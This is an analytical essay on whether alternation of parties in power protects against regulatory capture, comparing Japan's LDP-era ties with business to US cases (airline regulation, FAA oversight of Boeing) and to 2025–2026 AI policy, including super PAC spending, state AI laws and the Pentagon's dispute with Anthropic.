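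The opposition parties outnumbered the government in the lower house after the 2024 election but couldn't agree on whether to ban company donations or restrict them. In October 2026 a committee of that house had three bills before it, which 日本時事新聞's *企業・団体献金の3法案、衆院政治改革特別委に付託* (2026) compares:

| Sponsors | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| The LDP and its partner Ishin | Ask a panel of experts to reach a conclusion by 30 September 2027 |
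| Two centrist opposition groups | Let each party accept company donations at only one branch per prefecture, and lower some limits |
| Two smaller opposition parties | Ban company donations and company purchases of tickets to fundraising events |

Only the LDP's bill would leave every current limit in place. Those limits allow a company with capital below one billion yen to give parties 7.5 million yen a year. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua relayed a magazine investigation into such donations in *Japanese media report alleged illegal political donations to PM Takaichi* (2026). According to the magazine, four companies in one corporate group each gave exactly 7.5 million yen in November 2025 to a local LDP branch headed by Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, for a total of 30 million yen (about $190,000). Her office had not yet replied to the magazine.

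Voters have punished the LDP without ending its exchange with business. This fits the idea that companies value a party's long-term prospects more than its current seats. The party might have had to give up more if its rivals had looked able to stay in power for a decade.

### American agencies under both parties

The United States provides a clearer answer to whether capture requires one-party rule, since theories of capture developed largely from American agencies. The Civil Aeronautics Board regulated airlines from 1938 until Congress deregulated them in 1978. The presidency changed parties four times in that period, and the law allowed neither party more than three of the board's five seats. Yet between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications from companies seeking to become major carriers and approved none. The board did not regulate flights within California, and some of them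 cost less than half as much as flights of similar distance elsewhere.

Carpenter and Moss do not consider capture fully proved even in the case of the US Civil Aeronautics Board, but if the board was captured, changes of government did not prevent it. Airlines, their unions and many towns with subsidised air services liked the system, so neither party had much reason to attack it. It ended after inflation had made high fares a political issue, and leaders of both parties supported ending it.

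The Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of Boeing is a more recent case. The agency let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the company's aircraft. It adopted the rules for this under George W. Bush, approved Boeing's participation under Barack Obama, and certified the 737 MAX early in Donald Trump's first term. In October 2018, large majorities of both parties in Congress passed a law that encouraged the agency to delegate more. A 737 MAX crashed that month and another crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in all.

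Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the agency about software involved in both crashes. Their deception explains part of the failure, and delegation can be sensible when a company's engineers know its aircraft best. But the agency had made itself dependent on Boeing for information, and three administrations had accepted that dependence. Republicans and Democrats both wanted Boeing to compete with Airbus, its European rival.

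These cases show that capture does not require one-party rule, though one-party rule may still have made Japan's ties tighter and more widespread. The American cases also suggest that changes of government help only if the parties disagree about the industry, because otherwise the new government has no reason to look for its predecessor's mistakes.

### AI money on both sides

AI companies and their investors have tried to win allies in both American parties. Much of their election money goes to super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns if they do not coordinate with the candidates. These committees spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

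Two networks supplied the money, and each has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million, and its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave its money to an affiliated nonprofit on condition that it not be used in elections, but that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million himself.

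A company would insure itself against changes of government by supporting friendly candidates in both parties. The idea came from the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC did this in 2024 and also spent heavily against the industry's critics. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes a similar aim for the AI industry's political spending, which is to block state rules and punish the legislators who promote them.

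The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's law on frontier AI, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Together they spent nearly half as much as the LDP's largest corporate donor gave the party's fundraising body over 46 years, not adjusted for inflation. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

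Most Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost as the Democrats won the midterms. Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman of OpenAI had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Election results, however, are a poor measure of what the money bought. Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats, where its help could hardly change the result but might earn a legislator's gratitude. A member of Congress with a safe seat can stay for decades and lead a committee, even as the majority changes, and can therefore offer companies some of the long-term security that the LDP offered, as the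 original American iron triangles showed.

In Japan, Keidanren asked for policies that most of big business could support, whereas the two AI funding networks want different laws and spent millions against each other. A legislator who offends one may gain the support of the other, which makes it harder for either to control Congress. But both receive money from people with a stake in the industry, so neither is likely to support a rule that every developer opposes.

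### Reversals in Washington

Federal policy on AI has changed direction several times since 2023. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, and that summer his administration presented regulation mainly as an obstacle to winning the race with China. One would expect such a reversal when a different party takes over.

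The next reversal happened without a change of government. In March 2026 the White House told Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI. Less than three months later, Trump signed the executive order asking for early access to some models. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan calls this a pivot towards oversight and links growing support for AI legislation to concern about national security. By October the administration had also negotiated an accord with the companies and set up the SI Force.

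Unstable rules must have causes other than parties alternating in power. Much of US AI policy consisted of executive orders and voluntary agreements, which a president can change without Congress. The LDP also changed its mind under pressure, but Japanese ministries usually turned its decisions into laws that lasted for years.

The Democrats' midterm victory adds some protection against capture, because the opposition will have more power to question officials and delay bills. Trump, however, will still control the federal agencies until January 2029. A Democratic Congress could demand CAISI's unpublished findings, for example, but could not easily make CAISI test more strictly.

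### States as a second line of oversight

State governments can act when the federal government does not. California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require frontier developers to explain how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents. In 2026 the Illinois legislature passed a similar bill that would also require independent audits. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the three states limit total penalties to between $1 million and $3 million, too little to deter a company that has raised billions.

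The states still make it harder to capture American AI oversight by winning over one party or one agency. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, so senators of both parties were willing to disappoint developers who wanted a single national standard. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court instead. Zweifel-Keegan explains that the Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft from June 2026, would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. Its sponsors have since moved on to the FRONTIER Act. According to Hashim and colleagues, as of early December none of the three main proposals still pending would override stronger state laws.

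Japanese companies had little need to worry about a second level of government, because the central ministries controlled most industrial regulation. Local governments could matter in nuclear power, where they delayed reactor restarts after Fukushima even when the national government wanted the restarts. That is some evidence that a second level of government can resist pressure that the first has given in to.

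California suggests that a secure ruling party and a valuable local industry are not enough for capture. Democrats have held the governorship and both houses of the legislature since 2011, and most of the leading American AI developers have their headquarters in the state. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict AI safety bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. But he signed a weaker one a year later, before the federal government had any binding rules of its own. The industry could not prevent a law, though it may have influenced how strict the law was.

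### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 shows a very different danger from that of a ministry protecting its industry. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. It thought AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and objected to the surveillance on principle. In late February and early March, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, told every federal agency to stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing business with it, even on work unrelated to the military.

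Anthropic challenged these actions in two courts, which reached different conclusions about two similar laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the record the government offered to justify its actions "slim". Lin also blocked the ban on use by other agencies and the order to contractors.

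In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the decision reasonable because a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation. The majority also rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation. Trump had appointed both judges in the majority, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* notes, but the dissenting judge was also a Republican appointee. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

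The Pentagon had a reasonable case for choosing another supplier. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military cannot depend on a company that keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. But this is not a reason for a contractor to stop using Anthropic's models for unrelated civilian work. The broader ban looked more like a punishment, and Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

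The dispute concerned what the government could do with a model, not whether a regulator had tested it properly, but it could still affect oversight. A developer that sees a rival lose billions may hesitate to criticise the administration or refuse a request, and it may give money to the president's allies for protection. Officials who can punish a company for its views can also favour loyal companies. Relations can change quickly, too. Anthropic joined five other companies in signing the White House accord four days after the appeals court ruled.

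### Protection, or a different kind of failure

The best evidence that alternation in power protects oversight is how parties behave in opposition. While the DPJ governed Japan, the LDP demanded an independent inquiry into Fukushima and a more independent nuclear regulator. A party has more reason to expose lenient regulation and limit the government's control over regulators when it does not expect to be in government. In the United States, a company that receives favours from one administration risks having the next one investigate them.

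Regular changes of policy can be dangerous even if regulation is no weaker on average. Suppose one country keeps its rules at strictness 5 out of 10, and its yearly chance of a serious accident is 1%. Another alternates between strictness 8, with a 0.5% chance, and strictness 2, with a 4% chance. The average strictness is the same, but the second country's average risk is 2.25%, more than twice as high. These figures are invented, but the result holds whenever weakening the rules adds more risk than strengthening them by the same amount removes.

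How much this matters depends on whether precautions outlast the rules that require them. A seawall still works after a government relaxes the standard it was built to meet, but a requirement to test each new AI model stops protecting the public as soon as the government drops it, because the next model may have different dangers. Companies may also delay expensive precautions if they expect a friendlier government in a few years.

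American developers seem less likely than Japanese companies to enjoy decades of steady protection. They can't count on one party as Japanese companies counted on the LDP, and the government has shown that it will act against a leading company. But events in 2025 and 2026 suggest that the rules may change before companies and testers have learned to work with them, and that a developer's treatment may depend on its politics.

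The AI industry could still get steady protection on questions where the parties agree. If Democrats and Republicans both fear losing the race with China or the investment that AI brings, elections will do little to make either party slow the industry down. The industry would then not need long one-party rule, just as the airlines and Boeing did not.
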